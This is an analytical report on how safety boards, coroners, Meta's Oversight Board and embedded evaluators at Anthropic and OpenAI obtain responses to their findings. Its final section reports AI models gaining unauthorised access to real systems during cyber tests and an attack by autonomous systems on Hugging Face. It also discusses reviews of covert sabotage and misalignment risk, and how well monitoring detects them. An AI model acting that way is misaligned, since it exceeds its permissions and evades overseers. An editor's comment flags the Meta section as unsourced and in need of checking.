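A board can raise its acceptance rate by asking for less. Suppose a board makes 40 modest recommendations and 10 expensive ones. Recipients adopt 38 of the modest ones and two of the expensive ones, so the board's rate is 80 per cent. If it stops making the expensive ones, the rate rises to 95 per cent, but two serious hazards that recipients would have fixed remain. The nuclear board's two decades without a rejection may also be partly a result of asking for less.

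The NTSB has an incentive to make recommendations that are easy to adopt. Its staff try to write recommendations that are "actionable, effective, and measurable", which is sensible but favours tasks that a recipient can finish and report. One adopted recommendation in its annual report was for a trade association to tell its members about a fire on a dinner cruise boat. In the statistics, it counts as much as a national standard for air tours. But the NTSB kept asking for the air tour standard for six years after the FAA had shown little interest, so it evidently does not limit itself to easy requests.

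The rate also leaves out most current disagreements. A refused recommendation lowers the rate only when the NTSB gives up and closes the file. At the end of 2025, 197 recommendations to the Transportation Department and the Coast Guard were open with unacceptable responses, more than five times the number those agencies had satisfactorily completed during the year. The FAA had 60 of these, ten times the number the NTSB closed against it. NHTSA, the highway safety agency, had a perfect rate for the year because it had no unacceptable closures, but it had 62 recommendations open with unacceptable responses.

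Acceptance means more at the NTSB than at the nuclear weapons sites, where an Energy Secretary could accept a recommendation years before anyone finished the work. At the NTSB, an acceptable closure normally means the recipient has reported the work complete. But the NTSB largely relies on what the recipient tells it and, according to its archived definitions, does not formally study the costs and benefits of its recommendations. On the four tests in the first section, its figures are reasonably informative about completion but provide little information about whether the hazard shrank.

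In the table, companies as a group did better than the FAA, although this law does not require them to answer the NTSB. This does not show that a duty to reply makes recipients less cooperative, because the NTSB asks the two for different things. De Havilland could revise a manual on its own authority, while the FAA often has to write a regulation, estimate its costs and defend it against the industry that must pay for it.

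Much of the NTSB's influence doesn't appear in the table. It counted 356 "safety actions" in 2025, some taken before its investigations ended. After a ship's crane dropped part of a wind turbine in Houston, for example, the operator began replacing the hoisting wire every five years, twice as often as its classification society required. Such actions, like the nuclear board's conversations with site engineers, can fix a problem without a recommendation or a reply.

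### The collision near Reagan airport

On the night of 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter collided with an American Airlines regional jet that was approaching Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. All 67 people on the two aircraft died.

In 2021, after two sightseeing seaplanes collided near Ketchikan, Alaska, and killed six people, the NTSB recommended that the FAA require charter and air tour aircraft to carry equipment that shows pilots nearby traffic and sounds an alert. The FAA had not done so by January 2025, when an airliner and an Army helicopter collided. The rule would probably not have prevented that accident, because it would not have covered either aircraft, but it might have made the equipment more common and a wider rule easier to write.

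The more immediate danger was a helicopter route that passed beneath the approach to one of the runways. In its preliminary report of March 2025, the NTSB counted 15,214 occasions in just over three years when an airliner and a helicopter near the airport came within one nautical mile of each other horizontally and 400 feet vertically. In 85 cases they were much closer. This information was available before the crash, much as NASA's records of foam strikes were available before Columbia's last flight. But accident boards mostly investigate accidents that have already happened, and the NTSB made its recommendations about the route after the crash.

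Those first recommendations, issued in March 2025, were urgent and narrow. The NTSB asked the FAA to keep helicopters off the dangerous stretch when aircraft were using the runway, and to find them another route. The Secretary of Transportation acted immediately. The FAA had already temporarily restricted helicopters there within days of the crash, so the recommendations mainly helped make that restriction permanent.

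The NTSB held 33 hours of hearings over three days that summer. It adopted its final report in late January 2026, with 75 findings and 50 recommendations. Nearly three dozen recommendations went to the FAA, whose answers appeared on the NTSB's website on 18 May. The Air Current reported that the FAA considered seven recommendations fully addressed and planned to complete more than half by the end of 2027. Some of its answers were vague about how it would proceed. The NTSB might not agree that the seven are fully addressed.

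In *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations*, Homendy (2026) wrote on 27 July that "we are no closer today" to addressing many of the serious gaps behind the accident. This doesn't necessarily contradict the FAA, since an agency can finish seven tasks and leave the hardest ones for later. Homendy credited Congress with "significant, historic steps" but complained that it had left for its August recess without a final bill because lawmakers still had differences to settle.

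An agency can decline an NTSB recommendation, but Congress can make it a legal requirement if legislators agree on a text. In January 2021 ships' anchors struck an underwater pipeline off Huntington Beach, California, and the pipeline leaked crude oil that October. The NTSB recommended better monitoring of anchored ships. In December 2025, more than four years after the leak, legislators put provisions into a Coast Guard bill that gave its commandant one year to rearrange the anchorages in the bay. The bill also required the commandant to consult suppliers about alarms that sound when an anchored ship drifts towards a pipeline, and to set up procedures for warning pipeline operators.

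The NTSB also has an audience that the nuclear board never had. It recorded more than 1.6 million website page views and over 685,000 media mentions in 2025. An FAA official who writes a weak answer about the collision knows that journalists, legislators and the victims' families may read it, but some of the answers were still vague.

### The Chemical Safety Board

Congress created the Chemical Safety Board (CSB) in 1990 to investigate explosions, fires and toxic releases at chemical plants and refineries. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Secretary of Labor, whose department includes the workplace safety agency OSHA, must answer the board's recommendations in writing within 180 days and give reasons if they decline to adopt one. The board also makes recommendations to companies, but they have no duty to answer.

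One of the CSB's longest disputes was with OSHA. In November 2006 the CSB published a study of explosions caused by combustible dust, such as fine sugar, wood or metal particles. It had found 281 fires and explosions over 25 years, which killed 119 workers, and recommended a national standard for controlling the dust. Fifteen months later, sugar dust exploded at a refinery in Port Wentworth, Georgia, and killed 14 people. OSHA began work on a rule in 2009. In 2013 the CSB graded OSHA's response unacceptable because it still had not issued a standard, and in 2017 OSHA dropped the project from its regulatory agenda.

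An explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers in March 2005. In August, while still investigating, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board urged BP to commission an independent review of safety culture at its American refineries. BP responded quickly, setting up a panel that October under former Secretary of State James Baker. The panel published a critical report in January 2007.

BP, which had no duty to reply, did what the CSB asked within about two months, while OSHA, which had to reply, had not done what it was asked after a decade. But BP only had to commission and pay for a review panel to satisfy this recommendation, and it faced lawsuits, investigators and worldwide publicity. Improving its refineries would take far longer. OSHA had to write a rule for thousands of workplaces and justify the cost. Together with the NTSB's figures, the two cases suggest that the size of the request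 and the pressure on the recipient matter more than whether the law requires an answer.

Because OSHA officials had a duty to state a position, the CSB could grade that position, publish the grade and raise the subject again after each new explosion, but it could not make them finish the rule.

In 2025 the Trump administration proposed closing the CSB by the end of September 2026, arguing that its work duplicated that of EPA and OSHA. Both agencies investigate chemical accidents, but they also write the rules that the CSB criticises. Closing it would leave them to judge their own regulations, much as the nuclear board's chairman had proposed leaving the Energy Department to inspect itself. The CSB survived at least the first year of the proposal. In June 2026 three Supreme Court justices counted it among the agencies whose leaders could be dismissed under a new ruling, according to the law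 firm DLA Piper (2026).

### Removing board members

The President nominates the NTSB's five members and the Senate confirms them. By statute, the President may remove a member only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". On 5 May 2025, about three months into the collision investigation, President Trump removed the vice chairman, Alvin Brown, whose term ran until the end of 2026. Democracy Forward, the legal group representing Brown, says the White House gave no explanation. Jeff Guzzetti, a former NTSB investigator, told the *Washington Post* that it was the first such removal in modern history (quoted in Hoodline, 2026).

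Brown sued and later added a claim of racial discrimination. Fortune (2025) reported that the administration asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that the statutory protection was unconstitutional.

The White House removed a second member, Todd Inman, in March 2026. Inman had been a public face of the collision investigation, and his term ran to the end of 2027. This time the White House gave reasons, though only after Inman had announced his dismissal. PBS (2026) reported that they included allegations of drinking on the job and harassing staff, which Inman denied. If the allegations are true, they might have justified removal even under the old rules, so this case is weaker evidence of interference than Brown's.

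In June 2026 the Supreme Court decided a case about another agency, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). *Trump v. Slaughter* overruled, by six votes to three, a 1935 precedent that had let Congress protect members of such commissions from dismissal without cause. The majority held that the Constitution gives all executive power to the President, who must therefore be able to remove the officials who exercise it. The FTC makes binding rules, judges cases and collects penalties, so the Court readily classed its power as executive.

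It is less clear whether the ruling applies to boards that only advise. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the Court declined to define the limits of executive power, but held that an agency exercises it when it executes a congressional mandate against private parties. A recommendation does not bind anyone. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) quotes Chief Justice Roberts as acknowledging that "not all offices created by Congress necessarily come with executive power", though his examples were courts and the Federal Reserve.

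The NTSB is not purely advisory, however, because it hears appeals from pilots, mechanics and airlines when the FAA suspends or revokes their certificates. It received 284 such cases in 2025. The Court treats deciding such cases as an executive function. The CSB has no similar role and so would have a better argument for protection from removal, but the dissenting justices assumed that the President could now remove its leaders too.

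Moore (2026) reported on 2 November, in *Judge Upholds Trump's Firing of NTSB Official, Rejects Racial Discrimination Claim*, that Brown had lost the case. Unless a higher court disagrees, members of the NTSB can expect to serve only as long as the President wants them.

The ruling leaves the duty to reply intact. The Transportation Secretary must still answer within 90 days, and the Congressional Research Service points out that the Court has never questioned general procedural rules for agencies. But a President who dislikes criticism of the FAA can now dismiss the board members who write the recommendations as easily as the FAA's own chief. Even the threat of dismissal may matter, because members could soften a finding to keep their jobs, and outsiders would have no way of knowing.

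The collision inquiry shows no sign of that so far. Eight months after Brown's removal, the NTSB adopted a report with 50 recommendations, most of them to an agency in the President's own administration. Homendy complained about slow progress a month after the Supreme Court's ruling.

Congress can protect such boards in some ways without restricting the removal of their members. The Court accepted that Congress may set up independent agencies to help with its own functions, so Congress could create a safety board that works for it, as GAO does. The Senate can refuse to confirm replacements it considers too compliant. Congress can also require a quorum, which the Congressional Research Service describes as a way to give the Senate some control over what a commission does.

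A quorum rule can also stop a board from acting, as vacancies did at the nuclear board. The NTSB needs three members for a quorum. On 8 March 2026, two days after Inman's removal, its website listed three, according to Transport Topics' *NTSB Member Says He Was Fired Without Explanation*. The Senate had by then confirmed John DeLeeuw, an airline safety executive, to Brown's seat. But in August NTSB (2026) announced that Michael Graham, who had become vice chairman after Brown, would retire on 2 October.

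## Companies that must answer: coroners' reports and Meta's Oversight Board

BP answered the Chemical Safety Board although no law required it to. In England and Wales, a coroner can legally oblige a company to reply. Coroners are judges who investigate sudden, unexpected or unnatural deaths. If an investigation reveals a continuing risk to life, the coroner must report it to whoever may be able to act, such as a hospital, ministry, pharmacy or website. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has no such legal duty towards its Oversight Board but has promised to answer the board's recommendations.

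### Fifty-six days to reply

The Chief Coroner's guidance *Reports to Prevent Future Deaths* (2026) sets two conditions for making a report. The investigation must raise a concern that other people could die, and the coroner must think that somebody should act. The danger need not have contributed to the death under investigation. Coroners can consider whether the recipient has the resources to act. Two coroners can reasonably reach opposite conclusions on the same facts.

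The coroner can raise a concern but cannot prescribe a remedy. For example, a coroner could tell a pharmacy that its checks on repeat prescriptions look unsafe, but not which checks to adopt. The pharmacy would have 56 days, or longer if the coroner allowed it, to describe what it had done or planned to do, with a timetable, or to explain why it would do nothing. Because the report contains no recommendation to accept or reject, nobody can calculate an acceptance rate.

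The law sets no penalty for failing to reply to a coroner's report. In the *Report of the Chief Coroner to the Lord Chancellor* (2025), Alexia Durran, the Chief Coroner, explains that a coroner who has issued a report can then only decide whether to extend the deadline for a reply. Durran thinks this is right because "coroners are judges, not regulators", but concedes that some replies never arrive as a result. A coroner also cannot withdraw a report, even one based on a misunderstanding. A company that disagrees can only say so in its reply.

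Publication is meant to supply some of the missing pressure. The Chief Coroner's *Prevention of future deaths report and response publication process* (2026) gives several reasons for publishing reports and replies, including to let the public hold organisations to their promises. But under this policy, which is summarised in the Chief Coroner's *Reports to Prevent Future Deaths (PFD reports)*, coroners should send in the documents only after the deadline has passed, and the Chief Coroner may leave out replies that challenge a coroner's decision. The public may therefore see a report criticising a company without seeing the company's reply, even if its objection is genuine.

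### How many addressees reply

Researchers have measured replies mainly by looking for them on the judiciary's website. For *Preventing Future Deaths from Medicines*, Ferner, Ahmad and colleagues (2018) also wrote to the addressees whose replies were missing. Later studies include *Deaths from cardiovascular disease involving anticoagulants* (Anis, Heneghan and colleagues, 2021), which covers drugs that prevent blood clots, and *Preventable deaths involving opioids in England and Wales, 2013–2022* (Dernie, France and colleagues, 2023).

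| Study | Reports examined | Replies due | Replies found |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Ferner and colleagues | 99, posted April 2015 to September 2016 | 159 | 44 online (28%); 107 after requests (67%) |
| Anis and colleagues | 113, July 2013 to December 2019 | 181 | 72 online (40%) |
| Dernie and colleagues | 219, July 2013 to February 2022 | 360 | 47% online |

A reply may exist even if it is missing from the website. In the first study, letters to the addressees produced another 63 replies. The other two studies had no such check, so their figures are best read as the share of replies that the public could see. The same caution applies to a larger count by the Preventable Deaths Tracker, a research project that collects the reports. According to Patient Safety Learning, the Tracker found 1,495 reports with no reply, or 28 per cent of the total, and another 741 with only some of the replies due.

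Two of the studies separate companies from public bodies:

| Addressee | Ferner: online | Ferner: after requests | Anis: online |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| NHS bodies | 20 of 79 | 59 of 79 | 60 of 118 |
| Government | 7 of 19 | 12 of 19 | 5 of 17 |
| Private companies | 2 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 1 of 4 |
| Care homes | 1 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 1 of 9 |

The categories differ slightly between the studies. Anis and colleagues, for example, count general practices as NHS bodies, while Ferner and colleagues list them separately. Companies did worse than NHS bodies in every column, but sixteen replies due from companies are too few to establish a rate, and some of the same reports may appear in both studies. The comparison after researchers' requests is also unfair to companies in one respect, because freedom of information law obliges public bodies to deal with such requests, while companies can ignore them.

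Companies receive few of these reports. Private companies received 11 of the 291 sent between April and September 2011, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Summary of Rule 43 reports and responses*, which uses the reports' former name. The number sent to care providers may now be higher. In *Inadequate investigations* (2025), the law firm Bevan Brittan counted 34 reports about the care home industry in 2024 and 33 more by mid-September 2025.

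### What the replies promised

Ferner and colleagues also sorted the 201 actions that addressees described in their replies. The largest group, 62, were teaching, advising or warning people. Another 44 improved systems, staffing or monitoring, 32 were reviews, and 30 were new or amended policies. In the remaining 33, the addressee did nothing or put off a decision, and in 22 of those it maintained that its existing policy was good enough. The researchers thought that few of the replies offered a robust way to prevent deaths elsewhere, but they judged that the reports had prompted action that probably would not have happened otherwise.

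Two of their cases involved companies that made patches of fentanyl, a powerful painkiller absorbed through the skin. In the first, a woman died after a relative applied a patch that he had accidentally damaged while unwrapping it. The coroner told the manufacturer that nothing warned users about damaged patches, but the researchers could not obtain its answer. In the second, a nurse had advised a dying woman to soak off her old patches in the bath, and the heat probably released the drug left in them. This time the manufacturer contacted the medicines regulator, which could warn every user and issued a warning about heating the patches.

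Mental health reports produced weaker answers. *Institutional Abuse, Neglect and Harm in UK Community Mental Health Services* describes a 2023 study in which Baker and colleagues examined 210 replies about deaths between 2010 and 2020. That review lists three recurring faults: generic answers that avoided the coroner's concerns, references to existing policies that would not have prevented the death, and attempts to blame another organisation. An organisation can meet its legal duty with any of these replies, because nobody grades them as the NTSB would.

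Researchers don't yet know whether the reports save lives. In *Does Regulation 28 Prevent Future Deaths?*, Mitu, Elsayed and colleagues (2026) noted how little evidence there is that the reports work. On the four tests, researchers know something about replies and promised actions, very little about completed work, and almost nothing about the hazard.

### Naming the silent

At the end of 2024 Durran published a list of organisations that had missed the deadline that year without an extension. The law firm Ashfords counted 37 bodies on it in *Dodging the ‘badge of dishonour’* (2025) and called it the first such list by a Chief Coroner. But the Ministry of Justice had listed organisations that were overdue at the end of May 2013, so the practice had lapsed for about a decade.

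The list prompted some of the overdue replies. In September 2025 Durran reported that several had arrived since its publication, but 16 reports from 2024 still lacked at least one reply. Six months later, the law firm Clyde & Co reported in *Prevention of Future Death reports* (2026) that two replies seemed to be two years late.

The Chief Coroner's *Non-responses to Prevention of Future Death (PFD) reports* (2026) now appears twice a year. It lists 12 reports with missing replies for roughly the first half of 2025, 9 for the second half and 3 for the first half of 2026. The fall may mean that more organisations are replying, but coroners may also have granted more extensions or taken longer to confirm that a reply was missing. The page is also not a reliable running total. Organisations should be removed once they reply, yet it still lists 25 reports from 2024, more than Durran counted as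 outstanding in 2025.

Even so, 25 is a small fraction of the 713 reports that coroners issued in 2024. Durran's office had checked with every coroner area before publishing, which the researchers who searched the website could not do. Complete failure to reply is therefore probably much rarer than the studies suggest, at least in recent years, and part of the problem is getting replies from coroners' offices onto the website.

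The companies on the lists include the question-and-answer site Quora, the Boomtown music festival, a pharmacy and a nursing home. But the Ministry of Justice, which is responsible for policy on coroners, accounts for 7 of the 25 entries for 2024, so it is harder to argue that companies are the main offenders.

Embarrassment can also make a reply worse. A 2023 report by the IAPDC, an official advisory panel on deaths in custody, urged departments and private providers to put preventing deaths ahead of their reputations, and to stop their lawyers from fighting a possible coroner's report. A private care provider criticised by a coroner can lose contracts and attract inspectors. The criticism can also be remembered for years after the deadline for replying. *Death, social reform and the scrutiny of social welfare provision* notes that when the payday lender Wonga collapsed in 2018, the *Economist*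 wrote that one death four years earlier had come to symbolise what was wrong with the industry. The association lasted, though this doesn't show that an inquest brought the company down.

### Meta's promise to answer

Meta's Oversight Board began taking cases in October 2020. Users can appeal to it when Meta removes a post or leaves one up, and Meta can refer cases itself. The board chooses a small number of cases and rules on each post. Meta has promised to obey those rulings unless doing so would break the law. The Oversight Board is the only board in this comparison that can make final decisions, and it can do so only about individual posts.

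Meta can refuse the Oversight Board's policy recommendations, but it has to answer them publicly. It originally gave itself 30 days to reply and later 60. In December 2022, the Board criticised a programme that gave celebrities, politicians and other prominent users extra review before Meta removed their posts. Meta took almost three months to reply, then agreed to adopt 26 of the Board's 32 recommendations in full or in part. It declined, among others, a proposal to label some of the protected accounts publicly.

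Meta funds the Oversight Board through a trust, to which it committed $130 million in 2019 and another $150 million in 2022. The trustees manage the money and formally appoint the members, but cannot remove a member over a ruling. This gives members more protection from an angry executive than NASA's panel had in 2002. Changing the charter requires a majority of the trustees, a majority of the members and Meta's agreement, so Meta cannot rewrite it alone but can block any attempt to strengthen it. Meta can also decide not to add money to the trust. No statute backs the arrangement, and a user who objects to one of Meta's refusals has no regulator to complain to.

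### Counting what Meta carried out

The Oversight Board had made 191 recommendations by spring 2023. By the Board's own count, Meta had carried out, partly carried out or made progress on about two-thirds of them. By the end of 2025, the Board had made more than 300 recommendations and put the share at about three-quarters.

These figures are a stricter measure than a count of acceptances because the Oversight Board separates work that Meta has demonstrated from work that Meta only reports. It also counts separately the recommendations that Meta declined, ignored or recast as something else. But the headline share includes unfinished work, and the Board depends on Meta's money, so it has a reason to show that it gets results. Meta also publishes its own assessments, which include the category "work Meta already does". This category lets the company agree with a recommendation without changing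 anything.

Some of the changes helped ordinary users. The Oversight Board complained repeatedly that people whose posts Meta removed could not tell which rule they had broken, and Meta began to tell them. This change was cheap and popular, and it did not conflict with Meta's business. As with the NTSB, a percentage of recommendations adopted counts such a change the same as one that would upset a government.

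### The Cambodian prime minister

Meta refused a recommendation of that harder kind in 2023. In January that year Hun Sen, then Cambodia's prime minister, threatened his political opponents with beatings in a speech streamed on his Facebook page. Meta concluded that the video broke its rule against inciting violence but left it up because it was newsworthy.

On 29 June the Oversight Board overruled Meta and ordered it to remove the video, and Meta complied. The board also recommended suspending Hun Sen's Facebook and Instagram accounts for six months, given his history of threats and the coming election. Cambodia responded by declaring the board's members unwelcome.

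Meta announced in August that it would not suspend the accounts. It argued that a suspension would fall outside its normal system of penalties. The election had taken place in July, before Meta's deadline to reply, so Meta could have accepted the recommendation on time and still been too late to affect the campaign. Meta kept both of its promises by obeying the ruling and giving a public reason for the refusal. The ruling was binding only on one video, and Meta retained the more consequential decision of whether to suspend the accounts.

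### The changes of January 2025

On 7 January 2025 Meta announced that it would stop using independent fact-checkers in the United States and rely on notes written by users instead. It also relaxed its rules on hateful speech, including some that protected gay and transgender people, and cut back its automatic searches for less serious violations. Meta had asked the Oversight Board for advice before deciding whether to keep removing false claims about COVID-19, but it did not ask before making these much broader changes.

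The Oversight Board at first welcomed the plan to rethink fact-checking. In April, when the new policy had been in force for three months, the Board ruled on a group of cases affected by it. It criticized Meta for acting hastily and outside its usual procedure, and for publishing no assessment of the effect on human rights. It recommended that Meta make one.

Meta did not break a promise by doing this, because it had promised to answer recommendations and there was not yet one to answer. A company can also move faster than a government department because it can change its own rules without a public consultation.

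### A legal duty and a voluntary one

Coroners can send reports to companies that would never volunteer for scrutiny. A coroner did not need Quora's consent to send it a report, and Quora could not opt out of the duty to reply. But the coroner's role ends once the report is sent, and another coroner who encounters the same hazard may not know about the earlier reply.

The Oversight Board deals with one company and can return to a neglected recommendation for years, which probably explains much of its better record. Meta also has its reputation to consider, because it created the board to show that it could submit to outside judgement, and ignoring the board would defeat that purpose. This motive weakens when Meta's leaders care more about a different audience. In January 2025 they were courting an incoming administration that regarded content moderation as censorship, and the disapproval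 of the board's members did them little harm.

The two records suggest that follow-up matters more than whether the duty to reply is legally binding. They do not show that a promise works better than a law, because the coroners' figures count replies while the Oversight Board's count policy changes, and a small nursing home is not much like Meta. Coroners' reports lack this follow-up, which Parliament could provide by paying somebody to grade replies and check that the promised work is done. Meta's arrangement includes follow-up, but only for as long as the company agrees to it, as with the access that AI companies give to outside reviewers.

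<!-- Editor: the pages supplied for this section contain nothing on Meta's Oversight Board. Everything on it here comes from general knowledge, carries no source markers and needs checking before publication, especially the funding, the charter's amendment rule, the 30- and 60-day deadlines and the recommendation counts, which stop at the end of 2025. -->

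## Outside reviewers at Anthropic and OpenAI

In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside researchers work inside the companies and publish what they found. No law required this, so the arrangements depend on the companies' consent, as Meta's does. Meta promised to answer its board, but neither AI company appears to have promised to answer its reviewers in public.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in September that every frontier AI company give "ongoing, employee-like access" to a team of outside evaluators. The evaluators would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess training as well as finished models. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work alongside a bank's staff. He committed Anthropic to the step whatever its rivals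 did. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, made a similar pledge on 12 September. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Altman was responding to a rival's promise and to public alarm about an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

### METR at Anthropic

On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving this access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models. Anthropic wanted to be publicly accountable for its decisions but could not publish all the relevant information, because some of it was commercially sensitive or useful to malicious actors. METR would therefore see the evidence and publish its conclusions. Anthropic cannot veto the team's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. EconoTimes'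 *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the team had six members, who had company equipment and workspace.

On 5 November, METR published its most detailed account from inside Anthropic, on how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on computing, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, but would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3.

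Readers cannot check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. But Anthropic had a broad right to redact, because it covered any non-public information and the reviewers were there to examine that kind of information.

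### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the company's first assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the subjects agreed with each. Apollo Research is looking at whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR is examining misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. METR sets its own priorities within that run, subject to the agreed access and resources. Goodfire studies what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers, which led Mowshowitz to describe the arrangement as resembling contract work.

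Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is assessing whether OpenAI's own tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms in unusual detail. OpenAI must approve the staff who take part. Transluce can ask for more access during the six-week pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which also receives the complete findings. The public version may omit intellectual property and other non-public information, and cannot include results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

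Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer stay, with a team of six working within OpenAI for four months. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if it establishes the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo can tell readers so, which amounts to a very small duty to reply, limited to individual facts.

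| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the subject | Amodei's pledge gave a broad remit; reviews of risk reports follow Anthropic's own text | Agreed with OpenAI | Agreed with OpenAI |
| What the reviewers may see | Employee-like access to internal tools and information | A handful of models and their raw reasoning, selected tests, transcripts and safety case documents | Selected models, training data and monitoring records; staff whom OpenAI has approved |
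| Who controls publication | METR, subject to redactions | Transluce, subject to redactions and the ban on internal-only models | Apollo, subject to redactions and the rule on conversations |
| How the access can end | Anthropic could withdraw it | It expires after six weeks, with a fuller assessment intended for early 2027 | It expires after four months |
| Promise to answer findings publicly | None apparent | None apparent | None apparent, beyond confirming or declining to confirm facts |

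OpenAI can also ask for time before publication. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the principles the company published for outside assessors in September include time to fix findings before anyone makes them public. This is sensible for a security weakness, since publishing it early could help an attacker. The nuclear board's recommendations also begin in private, but the Secretary's comments on the draft later become public.

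### METR's review of the misalignment argument

METR had been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports for a year before it got employee-like access. For METR's October 2025 review, Anthropic supplied existing internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. The review METR published on 20 October 2026 was much lighter, and it shows what a reviewer can achieve by reading closely.

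It dealt with Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports this with eight claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do serious harm without anyone noticing. Another is that severe misalignment across all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone undetected, given Anthropic's experience with earlier models and its tests of these ones. Anthropic also claims that if a model were misaligned, monitoring and restrictions on what it could do would probably prevent a catastrophe, though it called this only "somewhat likely" for hidden and pervasive misalignment.

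The claims give Anthropic several separate grounds for confidence. A model can be fairly safe because it cannot do much harm in secret, even if its aims are bad, or because it is well-intentioned, even if nobody is watching it. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's alignment training and safeguards.

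The reviewers accepted the report's conclusion but had a serious reservation about its argument, which depends on the limits of Anthropic's models. Anthropic is trying to make its models more capable, so that argument weakens with each new model. The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

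Jurkovic and colleagues worked under older terms that let Anthropic veto the review or redact any part of it, but Anthropic did neither. METR made minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments but did not change any conclusions. This counts in Anthropic's favour, although it would have been embarrassing for Anthropic to block the review five days after promising METR greater independence.

METR had far more access by the time of the November assessment, but Anthropic removed most of METR's best evidence from the public version. The October reviewers had read only the risk report, so their criticisms of its argument revealed little confidential information. A reviewer with deeper access can reach a better-founded conclusion, but outsiders may have to take more of it on trust.

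### Revisions instead of replies

Anthropic does not appear to have published a point-by-point answer to the misalignment review by early December. After earlier reviews, it revised its own text. METR (2026) reviewed the 11 February and 3 March versions of a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage Anthropic's work, and expected the public version to be updated to match the later one.

The same thing happened in May with a report on whether that model could automate research. Anthropic had surveyed its staff about how they used the model. METR (2026) found that the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to provide much evidence about the risk, and that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. Based on the report alone, METR would probably have rejected the conclusion that the risk was very low. It agreed only because other evidence had since emerged,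 including its own tests of the model. METR again expected Anthropic to revise the public report.

Correcting the text can be more useful than defending it in a letter. It can also hide the original mistake, but METR guarded against this by publishing reviews of both versions. OpenAI has gone somewhat further at least once. METR's *Updates* includes an October 2025 item on METR's recommendations about OpenAI's risk experiments with gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, and on OpenAI's follow-up.

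Anthropic gave its clearest public answer to METR because a legislator asked for one. On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, wrote to the company about the assessment of its research speed. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, replied a week later that the company "broadly" agreed with METR's conclusions. White refused to give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information, and conceded that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

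White's letter left out METR's most awkward finding. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day as the longer assessment, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from July's models was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An Energy Secretary could not lawfully have skipped part of a recommendation in this way.

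Measured by the four tests, the misalignment review received no timely public reply, though nobody had set a deadline. It assessed an argument rather than making numbered recommendations, so Anthropic had less to accept or reject. There is no public sign yet that Anthropic has completed any work in response. The review itself did not make the models safer, since METR thought the risk was low mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. The earlier reviews did better on completion because they led Anthropic to revise its reports, but better reports do not by themselves reduce the hazard.

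### What the reviewers have changed

The best evidence of an effect on safety comes from outside these reviews. In July Anthropic disclosed three incidents, found by searching about 141,000 transcripts, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, its staff noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the wider search that followed, of roughly 481 million transcripts, which found nothing else as severe. METR had not recommended the wider search, but having to share transcripts was enough to expose the gap in the first one.

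OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) indicates that the company widened its internal monitoring after outside researchers tested it.

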